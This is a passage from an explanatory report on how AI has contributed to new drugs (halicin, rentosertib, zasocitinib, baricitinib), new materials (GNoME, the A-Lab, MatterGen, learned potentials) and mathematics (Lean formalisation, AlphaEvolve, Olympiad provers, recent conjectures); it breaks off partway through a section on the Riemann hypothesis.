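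## What has AI contributed to new drugs?

AI has helped companies find drug candidates faster, and one AI search pointed doctors to an existing drug that reduces deaths from COVID-19. But regulators had very probably not approved any AI-designed drug by December 2026. A new drug usually needs about ten years of human trials and review, whereas imaging software can go into clinics soon after its developers finish it.

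### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a *target*, a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent, lasts long enough in the body and appears safe in animals. Phase 1 trials test safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients, and phase 3 trials check the benefit in hundreds or thousands.

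| Stage | Typical length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target to first human trial | 3–6 years | Varies widely |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The first row comes from the review *AI in Drug Discovery*. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, calculated the other figures for 2011–2020. Together they imply that about 8% of drugs entering phase 1 win approval. Cancer drugs do worse, with less than a 5% chance of passing all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. In *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, the blogger bearablylight attributes 40–50% of failures to the drug not working in people and about 30% to toxicity.

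Companies use AI mostly in the first stage, to choose targets, screen or generate molecules, and predict which will be toxic. Its use in trials is less developed. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Redesigning oncology clinical trials with agentic AI* argues that AI could streamline trials and make failure between phases 2 and 3 less likely, but this is a forecast.

### Screening for antibiotics

In 2020 James Collins, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT used a neural network to find an antibiotic they named halicin. In the laboratory, they first tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, and about 120 stopped its growth.

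The team then trained a *graph neural network* on the results. This kind of network treats a molecule as a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). Each atom starts with a list of numbers describing its element and other basic properties. The network passes information along the bonds, so each atom's list also reflects its neighbours and, after a few rounds, their neighbours. It then combines the lists into one for the whole molecule and converts that into a probability that the molecule will stop the bacteria. The network learns which chemical features matter from the training data, so researchers don't have to specify them.

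Next, the researchers ran the network on about 6,000 compounds already developed as possible drugs. They tested 99 of the top-ranked compounds, and 51 worked (52%), compared with 5% in the training set. Halicin, which chemists had earlier studied as a diabetes treatment, stood out because its structure was unlike those of existing antibiotics. In mice, it treated infections with two dangerous bacteria, *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Clostridioides difficile*. The team also searched more than 100 million other molecules, tested 23 and found 8 that worked.

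Collins and his colleagues later used similar methods to find abaucin, which acts against *A. baumannii*, and in 2025 they used generative AI to design new molecules that worked in mice against gonorrhoea and MRSA. These are all laboratory results, and none of the studies involved treating patients. Antibiotics also suit the method unusually well, because researchers can test directly in a dish whether a compound kills bacteria. They can't use a dish to find out whether a compound will help someone with a chronic lung disease.

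### How Insilico designed rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Patients live three or four years after diagnosis on average. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine discovered rentosertib.

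The researchers chose the target using a program called PandaOmics. It ranked genes by combining data on gene activity in diseased lungs with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers then filtered the list for novel proteins of a type that small molecules can block. An enzyme called TNIK ranked first on the filtered list. Cancer researchers already knew of TNIK, and others had linked it to processes involved in scarring, but nobody had developed a drug against it for this disease.

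Insilico had tested its method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies pursued afterwards. The test shows that the method can anticipate the industry's interests, but this is weak evidence that it picks good targets, because most of the industry's targets fail.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated the molecules. The researchers gave it the structure of TNIK and chose to target the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel, ATP. They required each molecule to bond with a particular amino acid there, and favoured molecules that also reached into a water-repelling cavity behind the pocket, to reduce the risk of blocking other enzymes. They then selected molecules that were new, drug-like and practical to make, and synthesised and tested them.

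The first batches bound tightly to TNIK but would have made poor drugs. Liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, they interfered with enzymes that process other medicines, and they barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib. The work took about 18 months from target to preclinical candidate.

Rentosertib counts as the product of a narrow system because Chemistry42 supplied the new molecule. The project also depended on PandaOmics and the published TNIK structures. PandaOmics included some language models, but the project was finished before today's general models existed.

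### What the rentosertib trial found

The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 centres in China and treated them for 12 weeks. It randomly assigned 18 patients to 30 mg of the drug once a day, 18 to 30 mg twice a day, 18 to 60 mg once a day, and 17 to a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug.

The trial mainly tested safety. PUMCH, the hospital that led it, reports in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) that the most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, at 14.8% each. They went away when patients stopped taking the drug. Saintsing reports in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that side effects were most common in patients also taking nintedanib, one of the standard treatments.

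The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the Insilico team, gives these results for the 60 mg group and the placebo group:

| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day (18 patients) | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo (17 patients) | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

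A gain would be remarkable, because the standard drugs only slow the decline. The gain is also larger than roughly 80 mL, which *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives as the smallest change that matters to patients. But the difference between the groups is uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 mL, with a range from slightly below zero to about 245 mL.

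The measurements were noisy. In two patients, one of them on placebo, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, an error of 600 mL in one person's starting value shifts the average by 35 mL, more than the whole decline in the placebo group.

It is also unclear whether rentosertib adds anything to existing treatment. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs. The Insilico team saw a similar trend in patients with and without these drugs. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist outside the study, told Saintsing that he saw no added benefit from the combination and would want an explanation before a larger trial. Splitting the 60 mg and placebo groups in half left too few patients to settle the question. Cruwys also pointed out that Insilico had relied on the field's usual datasets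 and animal models, and that most earlier drugs for the disease had failed in later trials.

Insilico went ahead with a phase 3 trial, which will give rentosertib or a placebo to 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). The first patient received a dose in September. Insilico Medicine (2026) called this the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, although Generate:Biomedicines had started one of an AI-engineered asthma antibody nine months earlier. A parallel phase 2a trial in the United States is due to enrol 60 patients and will help show whether the Chinese results hold elsewhere.

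Rentosertib will face more competition than it would have a few years ago. American regulators approved a third drug for the disease, nerandomilast, in October 2025. A year later, Bristol Myers Squibb announced that admilparant had met its main goal in a phase 3 trial with about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose gave a statistically significant benefit and the 120 mg dose did not. Since two doses can differ like this in such a large trial, the result from one group of 18 patients calls for considerable caution.

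### Zasocitinib, and whether any AI drug has approval

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along in development than rentosertib. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme in immune signalling. In a phase 3 trial against deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib acts on TYK2 and how long it blocks an inflammatory signal.

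Zasocitinib, which is often included in lists of AI drugs, was designed more with physics-based simulation than with AI. The companies Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger discovered it, and their chemists credited a method called free-energy perturbation in a 2023 paper with identifying the molecule's core and guiding later improvements. The method uses a computer to simulate the atoms of a molecule and its target, gradually change the molecule into a slightly different one, and calculate whether the new version binds more tightly. The computer calculates the forces between atoms from physical formulas, whereas a neural network would have to learn from examples which molecules bind. Machine learning may have helped to sort candidates, but zasocitinib is mainly evidence for the value of simulation. Its target was also well established, since deucravacitinib, which acts on the same target,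 reached the market in 2022.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It therefore could not become the first approved AI drug in 2026, even on a generous definition of the term. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an industry tracker that had found no full US approval of an AI-discovered drug by mid-2026. Rentosertib cannot be approved before its year-long trial ends. But the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI, so nobody can rule out that AI played a smaller part in discovering an approved drug.

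AI has contributed to an approved new use for an older drug. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used a narrow AI system to search its database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill, for COVID-19. The RECOVERY trial tested it in about 8,000 British hospital patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those assigned to baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of the others, and the FDA approved this use in 2022. This is evidence of fewer deaths, which no trial of imaging software has yet shown. The AI's suggestion may only have made the trials happen sooner, because doctors were also trying related anti-inflammatory drugs early in the pandemic.

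### How often AI-derived candidates succeed

The most widely quoted success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), a Boston Consulting Group analysis. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (88%) had succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which the analysts consider about the historical average, though BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a current industry average of 29%. Ten molecules are too few to show a difference from either average, because 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%.

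*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the two figures. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at producing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has shown no clear advantage there.

Even the phase 1 result may partly reflect which projects companies chose. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes pursue familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The 2024 analysis covered only companies built around AI, so it left out work inside large drug firms. Companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely for their own drugs, sometimes when AI only sped up one step. They also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so a "failure" is hard to interpret.

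Newer data have not changed the picture much. IQVIA (2026), a clinical research company, checked which programmes had really used AI and found that their phase 2 success rates were about the same as those of other drugs from similar companies. This is mildly encouraging, because if AI were only getting weak candidates into trials faster, more of them should have failed in phase 2. IQVIA's sample was small, though, and had too few phase 3 results to analyse. Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials. Only 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2, and completing a phase does not mean the treatment succeeded in it.

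Drugs developed with AI have failed for various reasons. DSP-1181, from Exscientia and Sumitomo, entered trials in 2020 after less than a year of exploratory research. Sumitomo abandoned it after phase 1, although it had seemed safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* stresses that such decisions can depend on competition and strategy as well as on the molecule. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 failed in 2023 because it did not work well enough. Recursion dropped REC-994 in 2025 despite an earlier positive signal, and Schrödinger stopped SGR-2921 after two patients died from the treatment. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of AlphaFold, had not given a drug to a patient by mid-2026.

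### Are trials the bottleneck?

Clinical trials and review take up most of the time needed to develop a drug, which is why people often say that AI cannot speed up medicine much. If getting from a target to the first human trial takes 4.5 years, the middle of the usual range, and trials and review take the average 10.5 years, the total is 15 years. Halving the first stage with AI would reduce the total to 12.75 years, or by 15%. Even if the first stage took no time, the total would fall by only 30%, while halving the time for trials and review would cut it by 35%.

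Rentosertib's history fits this calculation. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares the drug's 18 months of discovery with an industry standard of 3–5 years, which implies a saving of 1.5–3.5 years. Insilico puts the standard at 2.5–4 years, which implies a saving of 1–2.5 years. But 25 months passed between the last patient completing phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3, longer than discovery took.

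Bringing the imaginary drug that saves 2,000 lives a year to patients 2.25 years sooner would still save 4,500 lives. Faster discovery could also supply more candidates, but somebody has to pay for their trials. The total number of drugs in development has probably been flat for the past few years, according to the data firm Citeline in BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

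The claim is much less convincing about the number of new drugs, since trials fail mostly because the idea behind the drug was wrong. Of 100 average candidates entering phase 1, about 8 win approval. If better targets doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58%, about 16 would win approval, even if no trial became shorter. An AI system that could predict which targets matter in people would therefore do far more for medicine than one that designs molecules faster, but there is little sign of such a system in the phase 2 results so far.

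## What has AI contributed to new materials?

AI has added hundreds of thousands of crystals to the list of those predicted to be stable. Chemists have made very few of them, and many appear to be known compounds described differently. The same research also produced software that quickly calculates the forces between atoms, which has had less publicity but may be more useful.

### What it means for a predicted crystal to be stable

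A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms repeated in every direction. Chemists want new ones for batteries, magnets, chips and solar panels, but a proposed crystal is a good candidate only if it won't readily turn into something else. Atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, so a computer can estimate whether a crystal is stable by comparing its energy with that of the alternatives.

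The energies come from *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum-mechanical equations for a material's electrons. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 1.0 electronvolt (eV) per atom below that of the pure elements, and someone proposes a new crystal with three atoms of A for each atom of B. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A. Half of them would be in AB, so the average energy would be 0.5 eV per atom below that of the pure elements. If DFT puts the new crystal at 0.6 eV below, it is stable by 0.1 eV per atom. If DFT puts it at 0.4 eV below, it should tend to separate into AB and A.

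Repeating this for every composition gives the *convex hull*, the boundary formed by the most stable compounds and mixtures of them. A candidate on or below the hull counts as stable. The hull depends on which compounds are already on the list, so a later discovery can leave an earlier one above it. Some useful materials lie above the hull. The ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide, which interests makers of semiconductor devices, is typically about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, according to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026).

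### How GNoME found 381,000 candidates

By 2023, experiments and calculations had together identified about 48,000 crystals that were stable according to DFT. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's GNoME system enlarged this list. The team first trained graph neural networks, the type of network that found halicin, to predict the energies of about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database.

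Software then generated more than a billion candidates over the whole project by altering known crystals, for example by replacing some of the atoms of one element with atoms of a similar element. The networks predicted the candidates' energies, and the team discarded those that looked unstable and used DFT to calculate the energies of some of the rest. The team added all the DFT results, including those that contradicted the networks' predictions, to the training data for the next round. A second version of the loop began with chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

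After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the networks selected passed the DFT check, up from less than 6% at the start. This "hit rate", as Merchant and colleagues call it, is a benchmark result that measures how often the networks' predictions match a calculation. It doesn't measure how many of the crystals a laboratory could make.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials already in the databases. Only 381,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other, and this is the better figure to quote. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), gave both figures, but others soon dropped the distinction. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), for instance, credits GNoME with over 2.2 million new stable materials.

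Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted, which is the best evidence that some of its predictions are right. We can't infer from this what share of the 381,000 could exist, and GNoME played no part in making those 736.

### The A-Lab and its correction

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley built to close the gap between predicting compounds and making them. Software trained on published recipes suggests which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the product, and an instrument fires X-rays at it. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so the software can identify the product by comparing the measured pattern with those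 expected from different structures. If the target compound makes up no more than half of the sample, the software tries another recipe.

The software uses earlier failures to plan later recipes. When the lab tried to make one calcium iron phosphate, it kept producing two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The software found a route that avoided them and raised the yield by about 70%.

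The team originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (March 2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined those compounds and two more that the lab had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

Their main objection concerned disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same set of positions at random. A standard DFT calculation can't represent a position that is part sodium and part potassium, so the databases list ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero, whereas the heat of a furnace usually favours random mixing. A laboratory trying to make a "new" ordered crystal may therefore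 produce a disordered one that chemists have known for decades. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened with two-thirds of the claimed successes.

X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish an ordered crystal from its disordered version. The ordered crystal's pattern may differ only by a few extra peaks, which can be too faint to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues found that the A-Lab's software had accepted ordered structures without good evidence of the order, and that mixtures of known compounds explained some patterns better.

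The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, judged four results inconclusive and removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The count is now 36 of 57, including partly disordered versions of the targets. The work is still a useful demonstration of automation, because the robots made most of their targets with little supervision, but it is no longer evidence that they discovered anything.

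### Are GNoME's crystals new, possible or useful?

Disorder is also a problem for GNoME. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined part of GNoME's database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. One entry puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size and would almost certainly mix. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten of the stable entries at random and found that each had a structure closely related to that of a compound chemists had already made.

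Some entries would be useless even if they were stable. More than 18,000 contain actinium, promethium or protactinium, which are radioactive and don't occur naturally in usable quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope.

Ten entries are a small sample, but a larger analysis supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used another machine-learning model to predict which GNoME structures chemists could make. About 70% of the four-element structures it accepted contained at least two metals whose atoms are similar enough in size that they might share positions in the crystal. The model couldn't account for this kind of disorder, so it probably accepted too many structures.

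Silicon Republic reported that a DeepMind spokesperson told The Register the company stood by all the claims in its paper. DeepMind and its critics can both be right about much of this, because a crystal on the hull calculated with DFT may still be a minor variation on a known compound, or impossible to make in its ordered form.

The best recent test of such databases is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (November 2026), in which Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that the Materials Project or two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc. Three compounds formed ordered structures that a database had predicted and nobody had reported before. Ten came out disordered, and eleven separated into several compounds.

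Small chemical changes could determine whether a compound formed. A compound of titanium, platinum and silicon formed as predicted, but the corresponding compound with germanium did not, although the databases listed it as slightly more stable. The team used only one method of synthesis, so other methods might produce some of the compounds that did not form.

The team also used a model that estimates, from the formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. It gave a probability above 50% to nine of the ten targets that came out disordered, and 20% or less to the three new compounds. Chemists could use such a model to avoid many wasted experiments, but it would have helped little with the targets that separated, because most of them also had low scores.

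Chemists who choose their targets carefully can do much better. Gautier and colleagues calculated energies within one well-understood chemical family and tried to make 16 compounds. Fifteen formed as predicted, according to a later account by Di Gianluca and colleagues. But another group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides, and none of its 15 candidates formed, so a success rate from one kind of chemistry is a poor guide to another.

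### MatterGen and the material that was already known

GNoME produces a catalogue that researchers must then search for materials with useful properties. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MatterGen, which instead generates crystals to meet a specification. MatterGen is a *diffusion model*, like many image generators. During training, software gradually scrambled the elements, the atoms' positions and the shape of the repeating unit in about 600,000 crystals, and the network learned to reverse the scrambling. To make a new crystal, it starts with a random arrangement and removes the disorder step by step.

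The team then trained the model further on crystals labelled with a property, so that users could ask for a particular value. The model needed only 5,000 labelled examples for *bulk modulus*, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. Limited to 180 DFT calculations of this property, MatterGen found 106 new structures with a calculated value above 400 gigapascals (GPa), while a search of existing candidates found 40.

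For the laboratory test, the team generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values, narrowed them to 75 and chose four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing a disordered version of a tantalum chromium oxide that MatterGen had generated for a target of 200 GPa. The team's best estimate of the real value was 169 GPa, within 20% of the target. This was the highest of four measurements, which averaged 158 GPa, 21% below the target. The team preferred the highest because the powder sample was probably not fully compact.

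Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound wasn't new either. Chemists had reported essentially the same material in 1971, with a slightly different ratio of tantalum to chromium. That material was in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check, and ordered versions of it were in the training data. Juelsholt also found that the original analysis of the X-ray pattern had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. In his own analysis, the sample's composition was closer to that of the known compound than to the one MatterGen had proposed. The known compound is also harder to compress, at 181 GPa.

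Zeni and colleagues had anticipated problems with disorder and wrote software to detect it, but the software missed this case. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, cites the case as a sign that disorder remains hard for generative models. Still, MatterGen can evidently propose compounds that are possible to make, since it has generated more than 2,000 crystals that chemists had made but that were not in its training data.

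Generative AI's advantage over simpler methods is less clear. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative techniques with older ones, such as swapping similar ions in known compounds. Ion swapping was better at producing new stable materials, though many closely resembled known ones. The generative techniques were better at proposing new structural frameworks. Without generative AI, chemists would therefore still have a good but less varied source of candidates.

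### Learned potentials

DFT can also calculate the forces on atoms, which lets researchers simulate how a material melts or how lithium moves through a battery. A simulation has to recalculate these forces each time the atoms move. With steps of a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), simulating a nanosecond takes a million calculations. DFT is so slow that such simulations usually cover only a few hundred atoms for less than a nanosecond.

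A *learned interatomic potential* is a neural network that does this job much faster. It is trained on DFT calculations for many arrangements of atoms, then predicts the energy and forces for new arrangements. Researchers used to train a separate potential for each material. Newer potentials, such as MACE-MP-0 and Microsoft's MatterSim, cover a wide range of materials without retraining.

GNoME also produced a potential of this kind. DeepMind's team tested whether it could identify which of 623 compositions outside its training data would let ions flow unusually fast, a property needed for solid batteries. Its predictions became more accurate as the team added training data. On one difficult material, it also predicted forces better than a leading potential trained on hundreds of structures of that material. However, these tests measured agreement with DFT, and even a potential that matched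 DFT perfectly would reproduce DFT's errors.

Learned potentials may nonetheless matter more than the new crystals, because they are useful for existing materials and also speed up the search for new ones. Zeni and colleagues used MatterSim to discard weak candidates before running DFT. Faster energy calculations could also make it practical to compare the many arrangements needed to model disorder. The evidence so far is mostly benchmarks and use by researchers.

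All these systems are narrow. MatterGen and the general-purpose potentials are broad enough within their field to count as domain foundation models.

### Language models in the laboratory

General models have begun to direct robotic laboratories. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio et al., 2026), language-model agents ran 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a standard battery material. The agents kept a written hypothesis about how the process worked and tested it both where it predicted good films and where it predicted failure, since a wrong hypothesis may pass easy tests by luck. The experiments showed that crystals began to form abruptly above a certain temperature and grew best at 650–690°C. These findings concern how to make a familiar material, and a person can read and check them.

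The original A-Lab worked in open air, so it couldn't handle materials that react with air or moisture. A newer version, described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), works inside a sealed glovebox and uses language-model agents to study lithium compounds for batteries. People still do part of the measurement work.

Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that materials science has too little data, and synthesis is too complicated, for AI to succeed without chemical insight. Robotic laboratories could ease the data shortage because they can record every failure, whereas published papers mostly report recipes that worked. Only about 30% of the 353 recipes that the first A-Lab tried produced their targets, but the failures gave its software data on which reactions to avoid.

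No compound first proposed by GNoME or MatterGen appears to be in commercial use as of December 2026. It is early to expect one, since a new material must also be cheap, durable and possible to manufacture in bulk. Companies may have used machine learning to adjust existing alloys or battery ingredients, but its contribution to such products would be hard to trace. Cheetham and Seshadri say that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that were already known, so a longer list of compounds could eventually lead to useful materials if those on it are real.

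### The productivity study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It appeared to offer a rare randomised measurement of what AI adds to a working laboratory. The paper described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to different teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

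The paper received wide press coverage and praise from two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. In January 2025 a computer scientist contacted them with doubts about it, and they took the matter to the university. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. It didn't publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

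People still repeat the paper's figures, and a claim that AI helped scientists discover 44% more materials almost certainly comes from it. Chemists might have been more suspicious of the number, because they know how hard it can be to establish that even one compound is new. Given MIT's statement, the paper provides no evidence on whether AI tools help materials scientists. Estimates of what a frontier pause would forgo should leave its figures out, because there is no sound way to adjust a result when the data behind it can't be trusted.

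## What have general models contributed to mathematics and computer science?

In 2026 general models helped to prove several famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. They have also found algorithms that save Google a measurable share of its computing. Disputes about whether a proof is valid tend to be short, because software can check it, whereas chemists can argue for years about whether a robot made a new compound. Most of the famous theorems have no practical use so far.

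### Why cheap checking helps

A model that is nearly always wrong can still be useful if checking its answers costs little. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Checking all 5,000 would cost $250 at five cents each, but $5 million if each check were a $1,000 laboratory experiment.

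General models can now rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that this rewriting was the hard part of checking a proof by computer, because people skip obvious steps when they write a proof and Lean needs every one. Claude took 11 days to write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years, and proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who was working on his own Lean version, searched the 13.4 million lines for signs of cheating and accepted the result.

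Cheap checks help in training too, since developers can reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, without paying a mathematician to grade it.

Narrow provers benefit from all this just as much, however. Easy checking helps explain why AI has done better at mathematics than at drug design, but not why general models overtook systems built for mathematics. Part of the reason is probably that people had formalised only a tiny fraction of mathematics. A prover that learns mainly from formal proofs therefore has little training data, while a general model can also learn from textbooks and papers in ordinary language.

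### How AlphaEvolve improves an algorithm

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a general model, Gemini, to improve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and Gemini generates changes to them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and those that score well join the pool for later prompts. The pool also keeps some weaker but unusual programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

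One of its results concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers spend much of their time doing this when they train neural networks. The school method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

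For 56 years, nobody found a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices that used fewer than 49 multiplications and also worked when the entries were replaced by smaller matrices. AlphaEvolve started with a standard search program and improved it until the program found a method that uses 48. Finding the method was hard, but checking it only requires expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine into the right 16 entries.

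Repeating the method on blocks within blocks increases the saving. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, with five levels of blocks, the new method uses about 255 million multiplications and Strassen's uses 282 million, a reduction of 10%. In practice, much of this saving can disappear because such methods need extra additions and move more data.

AlphaEvolve counts as a general model here because Gemini produces the new step and the evaluator only scores it. A general model that uses Lean to check its proofs counts for the same reason.

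### From specialised provers to general models

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from January 2024, solved only geometry problems. A conventional program deduced everything it could from a diagram. If that didn't solve the problem, a small language model trained on 100 million artificial examples added a point or line to the diagram. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9.

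That July, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42 on the year's Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean and learned by trial and error, much as DeepMind's chess programs had. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, but contestants get nine hours. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

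General models then moved from competition problems to open ones. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the change to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

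The Navier–Stokes problem came between these. It is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, and the question is whether the standard equations for a flowing liquid always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument that followed over how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on a rival proof. In November they published a stronger result, which holds even when no outside force acts on the liquid. They had also used AI heavily.

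### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any limit. There are about 37.6 billion below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. Formally, the hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on a single line.

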